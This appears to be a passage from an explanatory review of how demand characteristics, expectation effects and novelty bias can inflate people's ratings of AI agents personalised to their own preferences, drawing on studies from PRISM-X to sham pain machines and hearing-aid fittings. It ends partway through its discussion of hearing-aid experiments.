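# Demand effects when users judge agents trained on their own stated preferences

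## What is measured when people rate an agent built from their own preferences

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that fits a system's behaviour to what people say or show they want. It can produce an agent for one person, such as a chatbot that answers in the style its user asked for, a car that brakes the way its owner does, or an assistive device tuned to its wearer. To find out whether the fitting worked, researchers usually ask that person to rate the agent on a numerical scale, and treat the rating as evidence that the agent has learned their preferences.

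People who rate an agent built from their own preferences are not neutral judges. They supplied those preferences and may have spent an hour doing so. They often know which agent is theirs, and a researcher is waiting for their answer. Psychologists have tested each of these influences in experiments, but mostly with objects unrelated to AI, and few studies have measured them directly with agents of this kind.

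### The usual design

A participant first gives a *specification*, which is whatever they state or show about their preferences through text, ratings, comparisons between outputs, or demonstrations. Researchers then use it to build the participant's *own agent*. They can paste the specification into a language model's instructions, or they can fine-tune the model, which takes more resources and adjusts its internal weights until it produces more of what the participant preferred. The participant tries their own agent beside a generic agent, which had no access to the specification, and gives each a rating, called *reported alignment*.

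*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually large study of this kind. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave and rated language models' answers in conversation. The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate learned code for each person. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned and talked to four models side by side: their own, one fine-tuned on everybody's pooled ratings, one given a written description of them in its instructions, and the original model. The main instruction was to "rate the conversation with each model according to your preferences", from "Terrible" (0) to "Perfect" (100). The study was *blind*, meaning that nobody told participants which model was theirs, whereas participants in an *open-label* study know.

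In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), participants compare outputs, an algorithm uses the comparisons to select a candidate, and the participants judge that selection against a baseline with the method names hidden. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) applies the same design to a robot arm. Eight people gave 200 preference labels each, and the researchers used each person's labels to train a reward model, a function that scores how much that person would like a movement. The participants then rated satisfaction and personalisation separately. One training method scored higher than the unpersonalised robot on personalisation but about the same on satisfaction. The result of such a study can therefore depend on whether participants are asked if the agent feels made for them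 or if they like it.

### A gap of 0.9 points

In a hypothetical study, participants write a page on how they want an assistant to answer them, and a language model receives the page as its instructions. Each participant puts the same questions to this agent, labelled "your agent", and to a generic one, labelled "standard agent". They then rate both on the question "How well does this agent match your preferences?" using a scale from 1 to 7. The personalized agents average 5.8 and the generic agent averages 4.9.

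The tempting conclusion is that the agent learned something about its user, and that this was worth 0.9 points. That may be true. But a rating is a sum of several things:

rating = general quality + fit + inflation + random error

*General quality* is the rating the average person would give the agent without knowing where it came from. Clear and accurate answers raise it because nearly everybody likes them. *Fit* is the part of a person's rating that comes from the agent actually matching them better than it matches others. A curt agent has positive fit for someone who likes curtness and negative fit for someone who finds it rude.

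*Inflation* is the part of the difference in ratings that would remain if the agent's behaviour stayed the same and only the participant's beliefs about it or history with it differed. In the invented study, if the two labels were swapped and every answer stayed the same, any change in the average ratings would be inflation.

The rest is random error, such as a misread question or an arbitrary choice between 5 and 6. This error is not small. When Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the four models in the same sitting, the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. Random error averages out as the number of participants grows, but inflation doesn't, because reading the same label shifts people's ratings in the same direction, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated average.

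Subtracting one agent's rating from the other's gives

gap = difference in quality + difference in fit + difference in inflation + leftover error

and this is why researchers compare two agents at all. Suppose every participant is polite and adds half a point to whatever they rate. Their unpolite ratings would have been 5.3 and 4.4, and the gap would still be 0.9. Inflation that attaches equally to both agents cancels. Now suppose participants add the half point only to the agent labelled as theirs. Without it the scores would have been 5.3 and 4.9, and more than half of the gap was never about the agent's behaviour. A generic comparison agent offers no protection against this, since nobody worked on it and nobody calls it "mine". (The cancelling also breaks down near the top of the scale. A participant who would honestly give their own agent a 7 has no room to be polite to it, so equal politeness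 towards both agents shrinks the gap.)

### What could have produced it

People may rate an agent built from their own preferences more highly because it is a better agent for anyone. A page of instructions about tone and detail, for example, might improve a chatbot's answers for any reader. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the participant's own model scored 5.78 points above the original on a 100-point scale, while a model trained on everybody's pooled ratings scored 4.33 points above it. Compared directly, the participant's own model scored 1.46 points above the pooled model, or about 0.09 on a 7-point scale. Roughly three quarters of the advantage therefore came from training on human feedback in general. This split is approximate because people with different tastes also ask different questions, and a pooled model can learn to answer each type of question the way the people who usually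 ask it prefer. Some of the general advantage also came from length. The fine-tuned models gave longer opening answers, and every extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it.

Two other studies with language models support the same conclusion. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a reply personalised to a made-up persona they knew nothing about over a generic reply in 62% of comparisons. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, randomly assigned 331 people to an assistant that held their own profile, one that held another participant's profile, or a generic one. The second is a *stranger's agent*, built in the same way as the first but from the wrong person's profile. About 90% of the people in both profile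 groups felt that the system was tailored to them, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic assistant, which makes the question a poor measure of tailoring.

Researchers can also skip the rating and test the agent on *held-out choices*, which are choices by the participant that weren't used to build it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries and write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. A model with no personal information predicted 65% of their later choices. With the written instructions it predicted 71%, and with a record of their earlier choices 74%. Personal information improved the predictions, but most of the agreement required no knowledge of the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large test of models built to imitate particular individuals, likewise found them only modestly more accurate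 than the underlying model, with an average correlation of 0.20 between a model's answers and those of the person it imitated.

The quality difference can also be negative, in which case the gap understates fit. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had 20 office workers blindly rate replies written on their behalf on a 5-point scale. Replies based on a profile inferred from their real messages averaged 3.33, generic replies 3.09, and replies based on their own questionnaire answers about how they communicate 2.95. The self-descriptions may have been inaccurate, or turning them into instructions may have made the writing worse for any reader. If building an agent from a specification lowers its quality, the effect of fit could be larger than 0.9 points.

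A label could work by lowering ratings of the other agent rather than raising ratings of the user's own. In the wine-tasting experiment of *How context alters value*, identical wines scored 5.21 when people saw a price of €18, 4.19 when they saw €3, and 5.03 in a later blind tasting. Most of the price effect came from the low price reducing the score. The word "standard" might have the same effect on the other agent in the invented study, though this is a guess based on an experiment with wine.

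Two average ratings are not enough to distinguish these possibilities or to rule out chance. Doing so requires further comparisons that remove the labels and add agents built from strangers' preferences.

### Changed report, changed experience, changed preference

Inflated ratings have four main sources. *Demand characteristics* are cues in a study that reveal to participants what the researcher hopes to find. An *expectation effect* is a change in experience or judgement caused by beliefs about a system rather than by what it does. *Effort justification* is valuing something more because one has worked for it. *Self-consistency* is the tendency to keep later judgements in line with earlier statements and choices.

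Several effects can bias these ratings, and they differ in whether they change the participant's report, experience or preference. Demand characteristics mainly change the report, as when a participant privately thinks "5" but ticks "6" to be helpful. Expectation can change the experience, so that the same answer reads as more perceptive to someone who believes the system knows them. Effort justification changes the preference, at least in a narrow sense, because the participant comes to want this particular agent. Self-consistency can change either the report or the preference. Someone who asked for long answers may defend them out of pride, or may come to like them.

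In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them through their webcam, when nothing was being adapted. In the second of two experiments, people rated their own performance higher with the sham AI, but their error rate did not change significantly. They may have felt more capable or only said they did, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

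An experiment with beer shows how to separate a belief's effect on experience from its effect on what people say. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try It, You'll Like It*, served pub patrons a regular beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, one learned before tasting, and one learned after tasting but before stating a preference. Disclosure significantly lowered preference for the vinegar beer only when it came before the tasting. Its timing should not have mattered if the knowledge affected only what people were willing to say, so the knowledge had changed the experience of drinking. How it did so is less clear. Williams's *The Effects of Expectations on Perception* examines whether expectation acts on perception directly or indirectly, for example through attention.

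People's preferences can change when they read an agent's answers. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would speak for them on household energy. Occasionally a participant liked the agent's answer better than their own and adopted it. One man who had opposed automated control of appliances decided, after reading his agent's answer, that his real objection was to control by third parties. He and the agent agreed from then on because he had changed his view, so a rating taken at that point would overstate how well the agent had captured his original one.

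Someone who enjoys an agent more because it is "mine" has gained something, and for some purposes that is enough. But their enjoyment doesn't show that the agent learned their preferences, which is what people rely on when it acts without them. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, yet the match on new scenarios was mixed. When asked whether to slow electric car charging while renewable power was short, the agent was in favour and the participant against in every outright disagreement. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no personal information on the topic. Fell cautions that the sample is tiny and that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift from week to week, so the participants' later answers are not a fixed standard either. Still, the participants never saw these mismatches, and their confidence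 rested on the cases they had already corrected.

### Putting effects on one scale

The experiments on inflation use 5-point scales, 100-point scales, prices and other measures. To compare them, researchers divide an effect by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If four people rate an agent 4, 4, 6 and 6, the average is 5, each rating is one point from it, and the SD is 1. A label that raises ratings by half a point then has an effect of 0.5 SD. If the same people had used a 100-point scale and answered 30, 30, 70 and 70, the SD would be 20, and a label that raised ratings by 10 points would also have an effect of 0.5 SD.

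When each participant rates both agents, researchers can divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the ratings or by the standard deviation of the gaps between each person's two ratings. People who disagree about how high to rate often agree closely about the gap, and then the same half-point difference looks much larger by the second method. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses the first method for differences between groups and the second for paired ratings, and labels them *d* and *d*z, respectively.

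*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters varied cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 SD towards the hypothesis. For the four raters above, that is a fifth of a point on the short scale and about four points on the long one.

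## Demand characteristics: answering as the researcher seems to hope

Most later work on demand characteristics starts from Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne, a psychologist who studied hypnosis, wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. His team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up waiting for them to stop. Even when volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, they tended to carry on for hours.

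These were informal trials with three or four people in each group. The volunteers' explanations are more useful than the hours they worked. The volunteers always found some meaning in the task, for example that it was a test of endurance. Orne concluded that people who agree to take part in an experiment assume it has a purpose and want it to succeed. They try to work out what the study should show and, as far as they can, act accordingly. He thought they did this largely without being aware of it, so a participant who sincerely denies trying to please anyone may still have done so.

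### From a cue to a changed rating

A demand characteristic can bias a rating toward the result the researcher hopes for only if the participant notices the cue, guesses from it what that result is, wants to help, and is able to change the answer in that direction.

An open-label study of personal agents gives participants cues at nearly every stage. Orne counted rumours, recruitment notices, the experimenter's manner and the laboratory itself as cues, but he thought the procedure was the cue researchers most often overlooked. If students take the same test before and after a treatment, all of them know that their scores are expected to change. Someone who writes a specification, waits while a researcher turns it into an agent, and then sees a screen headed "your agent" is in the same position.

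Participants can also guess the hypothesis easily here, which is not true of experiments in general. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, asked people who had just taken part in political-science surveys to pick the researchers' hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Without any hint, 33% picked correctly, compared with about 15% expected by chance. A participant comparing "your agent" with "standard agent" has a much easier guess, since hardly anyone would think the researcher wants the standard one to win.

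Participants may want to help the researcher because they believe in science, or out of politeness towards someone who has spent the afternoon adjusting a device to fit them. Changing their answer is easy, since they only have to tick a box further to the right. When they compare two labelled agents side by side, it is also obvious which answer would help. This is harder to work out in many survey experiments, where each group reads a different version of a text and nobody sees both, so a participant who wants to help doesn't know whether to give a high or a low answer.

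Orne also tested the effect of cues alone. Two groups spent four hours, without any sensory deprivation, in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group was given the cues of a sensory-deprivation experiment, including release forms and a red panic button. The other group of ten were told that they were only controls for such an experiment, and had no button. On 13 of 14 measures taken before and after, the groups differed in the direction that sensory deprivation should produce, although only six of these differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level.

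He also proposed an easy check. Researchers describe the whole procedure to people who won't take part in it, show them the materials, and ask how they would respond. For personal agents, researchers would explain the study to outsiders and ask how they would rate "your agent" and "standard agent". If people who have never used either agent also produce a gap of about 0.9 points, the cues alone could explain the result. This would not prove that they did, since real participants might have reached the same ratings honestly.

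### Two phones playing the same video

The best-known measurement with technology is in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012). For this human-computer interaction (HCI) study, the researchers conducted 450 short interviews in Bangalore, 250 with auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 with students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, said that one "uses my new player", and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same.

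Of 200 people, 103 (51.5%) preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 (20.5%) preferred the other and 56 (28%) saw no difference. People were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other, which is the study's headline result. Among those who stated a preference, 72% chose the interviewer's phone, whereas unbiased judges would have split evenly.

The ratio depended on both the interviewer and the respondents. When a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 of 50 (70%) chose her phone and 7 (14%) chose the other, a ratio of 5 to 1. With a local interviewer, 38% of drivers chose the interviewer's phone, 18% chose the other, and 44% saw no difference. Students favoured the foreign interviewer's phone by 2.3 to 1 and the local interviewer's by 1.7 to 1. The increase to 5 to 1 among drivers is uncertain because, with groups of 50,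 the difference between the two interviewers could have been due to chance in this experiment, and it only just reached significance in the next one. The foreign interviewer also came with a translator, so the interviewer's status and the size of the audience changed together.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said the worse one was hers, 27 of 50 did. Among students, the number rose from 1 to 10 out of 50. The interviewer's claim could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality for many drivers, but for far fewer students.

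Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student, who had watched two identical clips, said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate and less blur. Dell and colleagues took such comments as a sign that people believed what they said. They may be right, but the interviewer had asked "Why?", and someone who chose out of politeness would also need a reason. Researchers can't tell belief from politeness here the way they could with the vinegar beer, because every participant in Bangalore knew whose phone it was before the video started.

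The 2.5 figure doesn't carry over directly to ratings of agents, because it measures how many people leaned one way, not how far they leaned. When two things are identical, a tiny bias is enough to decide the choice. If the undecided are split evenly, 65.5% of people favoured the interviewer's phone. If the differences in how much people liked the two clips follow a bell curve, that corresponds very roughly to an average difference of 0.4 SD in favour of the interviewer's. But the clips were identical, so the SD of those differences may be a small fraction of a rating point.

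The interviewer also called her player "new", and people may favour new things whoever made them. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) tested the effect of that word separately. Its 48 participants each used two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied the labels and the order of use so that the cosmetic differences would cancel out.

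Ma and colleagues report that up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", and that ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. These are the largest effects they found. With the chatbots, ratings followed people's preferences more than the label, and participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. Researchers who ask for both a preference and a rating sometimes treat agreement between the two as confirmation, but here they agreed even though the chatbots were identical.

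People also made 9.7% fewer misses with the "new" mouse. Politeness on a questionnaire can't explain that, but taking more care or an expectation effect could. The label's effect therefore includes more than demand. Still, it shows that a single word on the screen can shift opinions of a chatbot, even when no one in the room claims to have built it.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Other experiments measure demand by telling a randomly chosen group of participants the hypothesis and comparing their answers with everyone else's. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports an average effect of 0.21 SD from such manipulations. The confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.31, so the average is fairly well established, but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects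 follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about one in four would go against the hypothesis and about one in five would exceed half an SD in its favour. A researcher who subtracts 0.21 SD from a rating as a standard correction would often correct by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

Part of the spread comes from how strongly the researcher signals the hoped-for answer. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*) ran 11 standard economic tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest, with about 19,000 online participants. Some participants read a weak cue, which said the researchers expected people with these instructions to give or invest more than they normally would, and others read the same sentence with "less". The strong cue was "You will do us a favor if you" give more (or less).

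The weak cues separated the "more" and "less" groups by 0.13 SD on average, and in most tasks the difference could have been chance. The strong requests separated them by 0.6 SD (range 0.23 to 1.06). These figures compare two groups pushed in opposite directions, so if both pushes work equally well, each shifts answers about half that far from an unprompted answer.

Afterwards de Quidt and colleagues asked participants what they thought the researchers wanted to find. The weak and strong wordings had changed these beliefs by similar amounts. People who read the weak cue mostly knew what the researchers expected but changed their behaviour little. People responded more to the strong wording, which asked them for a favour. In Orne's terms, wanting to help made the difference, and studies that only check whether participants guessed the hypothesis don't measure it.

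Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better. They repeated five well-known political-science experiments with more than 12,000 people, including one on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country when they learn that it is a democracy. The researchers then offered some participants a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the theory. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. In samples from a survey company, even the bonus had no detectable effect. Many people in those samples hadn't taken in the hypothesis they were shown, and people who miss the hypothesis are unlikely to adjust their answers to fit it.

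Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, found the same result with 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, another website for paid participants. Their three experiments used a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Reading the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about the study's purpose, but not their choices, judgements or attitudes.

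In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) reused the "do us a favor" wording to test whether a dishonest researcher could fake a result with it. They requested high answers in one condition and low answers in the other. Compared with no request, these requests raised answers by 0.15 SD and lowered them by 0.08 SD on Mechanical Turk, and moved them by 0.10 SD in each direction on Prolific. Among 236 students, the request for high answers raised them by 0.10 SD, which was only marginally significant, and the request for low answers had no clear effect. The gap between the two conditions was around 0.2 SD online, a third of what nearly the same wording had produced a few years earlier. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the participant pool, the design or better quality checks may explain the drop.

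Opposite requests never erased or reversed a real effect in their data, but they created false positives in the larger online samples where the true difference was zero. This exception matters for personal agents because, if personalisation achieved nothing, the true average difference between a person's own agent and a stranger's would be zero, and a demand effect of 0.1 SD could be mistaken for fit. With 500 people rating both agents, an average gap of 0.1 SD (in standard deviations of the individual gaps) would be statistically significant more often than not.

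### Putting bounds on the bias

De Quidt and colleagues designed their cues as a tool for other researchers. Nobody can observe the rating a participant would give if they didn't care what the researcher wanted. But if researchers cue some participants to rate higher and others to rate lower, that rating should lie somewhere between the two results.

Take the invented study in which the own agent averages 5.8 and the generic agent 4.9. The researchers add randomly chosen groups who read, just before rating an agent, that the team expects higher ratings than people would normally give, or lower ones. Suppose the own agent then averages 5.9 with the "higher" sentence and 5.6 with the "lower" one, and the generic agent 5.0 and 4.8. The smallest and largest gaps that demand could be hiding are

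lowest gap = own agent, "lower" group − generic agent, "higher" group = 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6

highest gap = own agent, "higher" group − generic agent, "lower" group = 5.9 − 4.8 = 1.1

Even if participants were flattering their own agent and marking down the generic one, at least 0.6 points of the difference would remain. In a real experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had people alternately press two keys for ten minutes, with or without pay based on results. With weak cues, the effect of payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 SD, and with strong requests it was between 0.23 and 1.21 SD. Both ranges exclude zero, so the wish to please could not explain why payment made people work harder. Having the same participants repeat a task at the end of a session, this time with the added sentence, gave similar bounds and needs fewer people than using extra groups.

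The method requires that people, on average, go along with the request instead of defying it. The added sentence must also be at least as strong a signal as the cues already in the study. Otherwise the "lower" sentence weakens the existing upward push without cancelling it, and the honest rating lies below the lower bound.

This second assumption is reasonable in an anonymous survey, because a plain statement of the hypothesis is probably clearer than any accidental hint. It is doubtful with an open-label personal agent, because the participant has just watched a team build something for them and is already almost certain what the team hopes. One sentence about expecting low ratings might not outweigh that, or even be believed. De Quidt and colleagues warn that the bounds fail if participants are used to second-guessing what experimenters tell them. Narrow bounds in such a study could therefore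 mean that demand is small, or that participants ignored a sentence they found implausible. The bounds also cover only the effect of what participants think the researcher wants. Participants who rate an agent highly because they worked hard on it will do so in both groups.

### Resisting a guessed hypothesis

Some people push back when they notice that someone is trying to influence them, which psychologists call *reactance*. Orne described a gentler form. He suspected that cues work best when they convey a study's purpose without being obvious, and that participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest". A person who sees "your personalised agent" in large letters might therefore look for faults in the agent.

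If Orne was right, experiments in which participants are told the hypothesis underestimate demand effects, because people correct for obvious cues. The null results from online surveys would then be weak evidence about subtle cues, such as an interviewer's hopeful smile. But the evidence that people correct for obvious cues is thin. "Do us a favor" is about as obvious as a cue can be, and it produced the largest effects. When de Quidt and colleagues had the same people do a task before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and only 5% did the opposite. Mummolo and Peterson saw one borderline case in which people who knew the hypothesis gave answers that supported it less, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment.

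Reactance may still matter in particular studies. The meta-analysis includes enough negative effects that a researcher can't assume an obvious label always raises the rating. A small average effect can also conceal larger ones in both directions, because a few participants who resist can offset some of the politeness of others.

### Why the experiments disagree

The bias was large in the Bangalore interviews and almost absent in the online surveys. The studies differ in several ways, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

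One difference is that in Bangalore the interviewer stood beside the participant and listened to the answer, while all the large explicit tests took place online. Even the students in the study by Winichakul and colleagues followed recorded instructions over the internet. A comparison by de Quidt and colleagues suggests that another person's presence matters. They collected five earlier studies of a game in which people divide money with a stranger. Four varied how anonymous the players were, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. Giving changed by about 21% on average. In their own online version, it changed by 17% between the two weak cues and 42% between the two strong requests, so being watched had roughly the same effect as a weak cue, or somewhat more. Anonymity can also affect generosity for other reasons, so not all of that 21% is a demand effect.

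The type of answer may matter as well. Saying that one video looks better requires no sacrifice, unlike giving away money or pressing keys for ten minutes. But when de Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payments, people responded to the cues about equally. Payment clearly helped only in the key-pressing task, where it made people about 3.5 times less responsive to strong requests. The stakes were small throughout, so larger ones might have more effect. How settled people's opinions are may be a better explanation. People often have views on welfare or war before a survey begins, whereas they form a view of two video players, or of how well a chatbot suits them, during the study itself. None of these experiments directly varied how settled opinions were.

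The studies also differ in whether the person asking had made the thing being judged. The Bangalore interviewer said "my new player", so choosing the other phone meant criticising her work to her face. The people who wrote the online surveys had a theory but no product, so contradicting the theory offended nobody. People can be polite about someone's work without thinking about a hypothesis, which would explain why telling them the hypothesis has so little effect.

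Finally, the experiments measured different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand changed the difference between two conditions, and a general wish to please cancels out in that comparison. Dell and colleagues had people choose between two things seen together, so the whole bias favored one of them. This can't be the full explanation, because one of the political experiments also had people choose between two news stories side by side, and knowing the hypothesis didn't move their choices toward it there either.

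de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this literature and conclude that good design is normally enough and that the likely impact of demand is limited. For experimental economics that seems fair. But good design in that field usually means hiding the hypothesis, giving each group only one condition, keeping answers anonymous and paying people for their choices. An open-label study in which participants rate "your agent" against a standard one gives up the first two by construction, and often the other two as well.

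### Where studies of personal agents fall

Participants usually have to try a car, a robot or an assistive device in person, often with the engineers who tuned it standing nearby. They know who made it, talk with the makers and give an opinion formed within the hour. These conditions are close to those in Bangalore, as are the conditions in small interview studies of language models, such as Fell's, where the researcher and the participants developed the agents together.

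Demand effects are harder to predict in online studies of chatbots. The participants are anonymous and the researcher is absent, as in the surveys that found no effect. But if the screen says "your agent", participants can easily tell which answer the researcher hopes for, and their opinions are as easy to shift as opinions about a video player. PRISM-X avoided the most direct cue by not telling participants which model was their own. They could still want personalisation to succeed, but they would have had to identify their own model to favour it.

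In the invented study, if the SD of the ratings is 1.2 points, the meta-analytic average of 0.21 SD equals about 0.25 points, and the 0.6 SD difference between opposite strong requests equals about 0.7. The first would account for about a quarter of the 0.9-point gap, while the second would account for most of it and leave little for fit to explain. Measurements so far don't show which estimate is closer for a particular preference-learning study, because they come from other settings. The effects of explicit cues were measured in economic games, political surveys and psychology experiments, the Bangalore figures come from a choice between video clips, and the results for the "new" label come from chatbots that nobody had personalised.

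A direct test would keep the agent and its label the same and change only who receives the rating. Half the participants, chosen at random, would give their rating to the person who built the agent, and half would enter it on an anonymous form that the builder never sees. The difference between the two groups would show how much the builder's presence adds to the ratings, but not how much demand effects remain in the anonymous ones. None of the experiments described here ran this test with agents trained on the participants' own preferences.

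## Expectation: the effect of being told that a system was fitted to you

Participants who rate their own agent on an anonymous form that its builder will never see have nobody to please. But they still believe that the agent knows them, and this can change what they notice. When the agent recommends the cheapest of three hotels, a participant may take it as a sign that the agent has understood how careful they are with money, whereas the same recommendation from a generic agent would seem like ordinary advice. Answers that don't suit the participant are also easier to excuse, and the participant may have forgotten these answers by the time they give a rating.

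Anonymity and a neutral interviewer don't prevent expectation effects, because the participant is answering honestly. To measure these effects, researchers have to keep the product identical and change only what participants are told about how it was fitted to them. The closest experiments used a pain-relief machine and hearing aids, not agents trained on preferences.

### A pain machine adjusted to fake test results

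Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, used a machine that supposedly relieved pain on healthy young adults at McGill University in Montreal. The machine was a defunct electrical stimulator with about a dozen dials and switches, flashing lights and a buzzing motor. A small device hidden behind it sent a current that people could barely feel and that was too weak to relieve pain.

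Every participant gave a saliva sample for a supposed genetic test and wore electrodes for a supposed skin test. In the personalised group, the experimenter reported invented results and turned the machine's dials to match them while the participant watched. In the control group, the experimenter said the tests checked eligibility for the study and that the machine was effective in general. Both groups heard about 300 words of explanation.

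Participants then received short bursts of painful heat on the forearm, with the machine on for half of the bursts. In the first eight trials, the researchers secretly lowered the temperature whenever the machine was on, so that it seemed to work. After a break, they kept the temperature the same, and participants rated each burst from 0 to 100. Any difference in ratings between "on" and "off" was a placebo effect. An assistant ran this part of the session without knowing which group each participant was in, which removed the person participants would most obviously want to please.

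In a pilot with 17 people, pain ratings fell by 38% in the personalised group and 19% in the control group. In the main experiment, with 85 people, they fell by 5.8 points (11%) in the personalised group and 1.4 points (3%) in the control group, and unpleasantness ratings fell by 7.3 and 1.4 points respectively. The story about personalisation therefore lowered pain ratings by an extra 4.4 points. Sandra and colleagues report this as a standardised effect of 0.20 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36), which would again be about a quarter of a point in the invented study. The pilot's estimate was 0.50, but with only 17 people it could easily have been that high by chance.

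It is less clear that expectation caused the effect. The personalised group rated how well they expected the machine to work at 5.9 out of 10 on average, and the control group at 6.1. The groups did not differ significantly after the eight rigged trials either. If the story worked by raising expectations, the personalised group should have expected more. A single question may be too crude to detect a difference, or the story may have worked in another way. Sandra and colleagues suggest that receiving a personalised treatment might improve people's mood.

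One referee of Sandra and colleagues, in a report the journal published, made a similar point about the staff. An experimenter who adjusts a machine for someone may seem kinder than one who describes painkillers, and people may tolerate pain better in a friendly setting. Another referee was surprised that the control group showed no placebo effect overall, since the rigged trials should have produced one in anybody. If the control group was unusually unresponsive by chance, the 4.4 points overstate the story's effect.

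The uncertainty about mood matters for personal agents too. A researcher who spends half an hour interviewing someone about their preferences is giving them attention. Comparing the resulting agent with a generic one that involved no interview doesn't separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the agent's behaviour, which is one reason to use sham personalisation as a control.

### Who responds to the word "personalised"

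Some people particularly want others to see them as different, a trait psychologists call *need for uniqueness*. In the pain experiment, people with more of this trait benefited more from the personalised machine than similar people in the control group did (p = 0.014). A treatment matched to their own genes would plausibly appeal to them. But Sandra and colleagues tested many traits in an exploratory analysis without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably have come out significant by chance.

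An experiment with web messages found the opposite. Researchers led some participants to expect personalisation, then showed every participant either a personalised or a generic message. The personalised message was more effective than the generic one only among people who expected personalisation, and this pattern was strongest in people with a *low* need for uniqueness. Because the two results conflict, researchers can't use need for uniqueness to pick out participants whose ratings need correcting.

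The main result of the web experiment is more useful, because the message really was personalised. It implies that belief and tailoring can strengthen each other's effects as well as add together. Participants who know that an agent is their own may look for ways it suits them and find real ones they would otherwise have missed. Swapping the labels on two agents would then change the ratings of the personal agent more than those of the generic one, so no single number would describe the label's effect. To test for this, researchers have to try both labels on both agents.

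### Identical hearing aids after different fittings

Fitting a hearing aid is much like building an agent from a specification. The wearer describes their needs, a specialist turns that description into settings, and the wearer later rates the result. Researchers can also swap the settings without the wearer noticing.

In 2015, Naylor and colleagues gave 24 experienced hearing-aid users and 16 first-time users two fittings of about an hour each. Participants made decisions with the audiologist in the "interactive" fitting and had no say in the "diagnostic" one. After each fitting, they wore the hearing aids at home for two weeks, with settings from the same standard formula both times. Asked which hearing aid they preferred overall, 34 of the 40 chose one, mostly because of how it sounded. They had also rated that one higher, by 0.3 to 0.68 SD depending on the measure.

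Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger contrast at the University of Iowa in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*. Thirty experienced hearing aid users had a long fitting and a short one, in random order. The long fitting took 45 minutes to an hour and included tests of speech understanding in noise, tolerance of background noise and discomfort with loud sounds. The audiologist explained how each result would improve the settings. The short fitting took about five minutes and used only a hearing test. Each time, the audiologist programmed a decoy pair, then swapped it during a break for a pair with settings chosen at the start of the study. Participants wore the same pair for three weeks after each fitting.

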